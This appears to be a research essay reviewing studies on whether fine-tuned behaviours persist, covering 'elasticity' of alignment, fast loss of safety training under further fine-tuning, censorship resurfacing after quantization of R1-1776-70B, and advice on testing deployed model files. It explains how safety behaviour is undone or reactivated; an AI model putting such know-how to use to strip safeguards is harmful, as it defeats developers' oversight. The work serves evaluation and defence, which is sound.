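In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one. When the learning rate was low, removing only 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored much of its ability to count a. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations.

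They then fine-tuned models that write simple children's stories to stop writing plot twists, and later trained them to write twists again. In the fairest comparison, the fine-tuned model and a control model that had never been trained on twists both wrote twists in 12% of their stories before this retraining. After 30 training steps, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, so the fine-tuned model had kept what it had learned about twists.

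These were very small models, and higher learning rates changed the underlying abilities more, so the wrapper idea applies best to light fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) supports part of this idea. It compared models with different pretraining schedules that all behaved well after the same kind of fine-tuning. Prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour still revealed differences between them, so some effects of pretraining had not shown in their ordinary answers.

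### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a more general theory. They argued that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour. Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it:

bits needed for a token = −log₂(probability of the token)

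A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training reduces the total number of bits, and a larger dataset contributes more to that total. Ji and colleagues considered a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a small amount of new data. They derived that, up to a constant factor, the new data changes the model's fit to the two older datasets in this ratio:

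change in fit to D₂ / change in fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₁ / size of D₂

With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million tokens of alignment data, the ratio would be 10,000. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It reduces the vocabulary to two tokens and assumes that probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues consider the second assumption the theory's main limitation. A more basic problem is that the proof treats the model as trained on all three datasets together. Fine-tuning usually uses only the new data, so the size of the pretraining dataset doesn't enter the calculation, and the theorem is better read as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a proof about it.

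They also trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples initially lost the behaviour faster. This initial loss was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Another experiment gives weaker support. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier checkpoint's answers produced a lower loss than training in the other direction (0.159 compared with 0.202 in one case). Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move away from it. But the two losses come from different text, so one set of answers may just be easier to predict.

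### Newer tests of elasticity

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that rebound works in both directions. Models trained to give safe answers quickly lost that behaviour, and models trained to give harmful answers quickly returned to normal. The researchers left Qwen3-8B's base model out of the safety test because it already had safety training, which fits earlier evidence that Qwen base models have learned some assistant behaviour.

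They also found that narrow behaviours are easier to reverse. In a simplified form of their theory, the pull away from a behaviour that the model shows with probability p is:

pull = −p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbⱼ²

Here a are the next-token probabilities in replies that show the behaviour, and b are those in other replies. Suppose p is 0.9 and the other replies have four equally likely first words, so Σbⱼ² = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If every reply showing the behaviour starts with the same word, Σaᵢ² is 1 and the pull is −0.875. If those replies also have four equally likely first words, the pull is −0.2.

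In the experiments, models trained on safe answers that followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when the later training used harmless conversations. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the same applies to political behaviour, but if it does, stock refusals should fade faster than slanted answers, which vary more in their wording.

The researchers also trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the original training had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because the models had about the same score before the final stage. By analogy, a Qwen model that has stopped censoring might learn to censor again from fewer examples than one that never censored.

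The return of earlier behaviour may also depend on the individual training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links it mainly to examples whose answers differ greatly from what the aligned model would predict.

Compressing R1-1776-70B brought back behaviour from DeepSeek's training, not from Meta's pretraining. Llama-3.3-70B discusses these topics, so a return to Meta's pretraining should have made the model more open. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because rounding isn't fine-tuning, but it shows that compression can bring back behaviour from an intermediate stage.

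### When ordinary training weakens censorship

Training on ordinary conversations can reduce censorship by accident. Casademunt and colleagues trained their two censored Qwen models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. This training was a control for their honesty training, but it made the models more truthful about censored subjects. A randomly chosen Alpaca answer in the paper includes the false claim that Hades, the Greek god of the underworld, has six heads, so the accuracy of the examples is unlikely to explain the improvement.

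The researchers then kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's main text says that the models became less truthful, while an appendix says that they stayed close to the untrained models. Either way, the improvement disappeared, so further training alone can't explain the original improvement, and the source of the answers must have mattered.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers, written by a Western model, may have passed on non-Chinese values. The style of the answers could also have contributed, since the sample Alpaca answer is a plain paragraph and the DeepSeek sample is a formatted list of options. The comparison used only ten questions, too few to establish the size of the effect.

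*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) suggests that the subject of the new data also matters. The researchers took a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, and trained copies of it on either general assistance or programming. An AI judge then scored the models on ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals.

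| Further training | ANIMA score, 30 English questions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% |
| 5,000 general-assistance examples | 35.7% |
| 5,000 programming examples | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general assistance | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |

These percentages are benchmark scores, so estimating how much of the gain from the compassion texts survived requires a score for a model that wasn't trained on them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports 10.2% for the ordinary Llama base model and 20.4% after training on Alpaca. If the two studies' scores are comparable, the model trained on general assistance kept (35.7 − 20.4) / (60.2 − 20.4), or about 38% of the gain, with 20.4% as the baseline, and about 51% with 10.2% as the baseline.

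The score rose five points after supervised training on programming examples, but that could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning on programming halved the score, so training on code doesn't always preserve earlier values.

Part of the drop after general-assistance training may reflect a broader loss of ability, since that model's score on the benchmark's control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%. With only two kinds of training data to compare, it is also unclear whether programming data is unusually harmless or this general-assistance data is unusually damaging.

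Seawell and colleagues suggest that general assistance overlaps more with moral reasoning inside the network than programming does, because both involve advice and judgement, but they did not measure this overlap. If they are right, a Chinese model retrained only for programming would probably keep its political answers. Almost half of Qwen3-Coder's answers to Hirundo's political questions were censored or slanted, which is at least consistent with that prediction.

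### What determines whether a behaviour lasts

A simple approximation connects these cases. Let r be the log-odds that a model refuses a question about Tiananmen, so that 0 means a 50% chance and positive values mean that refusal is more likely. Let g record how much r changes when each weight changes. If further training changes the weights by u, and rounding then adds errors e:

change in r ≈ g·u + g·e

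If training on code changes the weights in ways that have little to do with political refusal, the first term, g·u, is close to zero and the behaviour stays. If they overlap, the effect grows with the size of the update, which depends on the learning rate and the amount of training. The second term depends on numerical precision, since fewer bits mean larger rounding errors. The approximation works only for fairly small changes.

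Suppose a model starts with r = 3, a 95% chance of refusal. Retraining lowers r to −1, a 27% chance, and rounding then raises it to 0.5, a 62% chance. If the software always picks the more likely response, the model answers before compression and refuses after it. If retraining had lowered r to −6, the same rounding error would have left only a 1% chance of refusal.

Testers should measure how likely a refusal is, as Cyberey and Evans did, and not only whether one appears, because a model that answers correctly but was close to refusing is more likely to start refusing again after compression.

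### Test the exact files that people will use

Testers need to check the exact files that will be deployed, with the same chat template and software. Testing the 16-bit model is not enough if users will run an 8-bit or 4-bit version. If a company offers several compressed versions, it should test each one.

Two compressed files from the same training run could also behave differently, depending on how the developer packaged the model. If the developer trained a small addition to frozen weights and keeps it separate at 16 bits, compression rounds only the frozen weights. If the developer merges the addition into those weights first, compression rounds the trained changes as well.

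Testers should ask the same matched questions before and after every merge, compression or further round of training, and grade the answers for slant as well as refusals. Rager and colleagues' crawler could not show whether compression also made R1-1776-70B's answers more slanted.

Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its files, but they can ask the provider what precision the model runs at and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes it.

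If other people are likely to train the model further, testers can first train a copy of it on a small set of censored answers, and do the same with a similar model that never censored. If the copy learns to censor much faster than the other model, it probably still carries a trace of its earlier training, even if its current answers are accurate.
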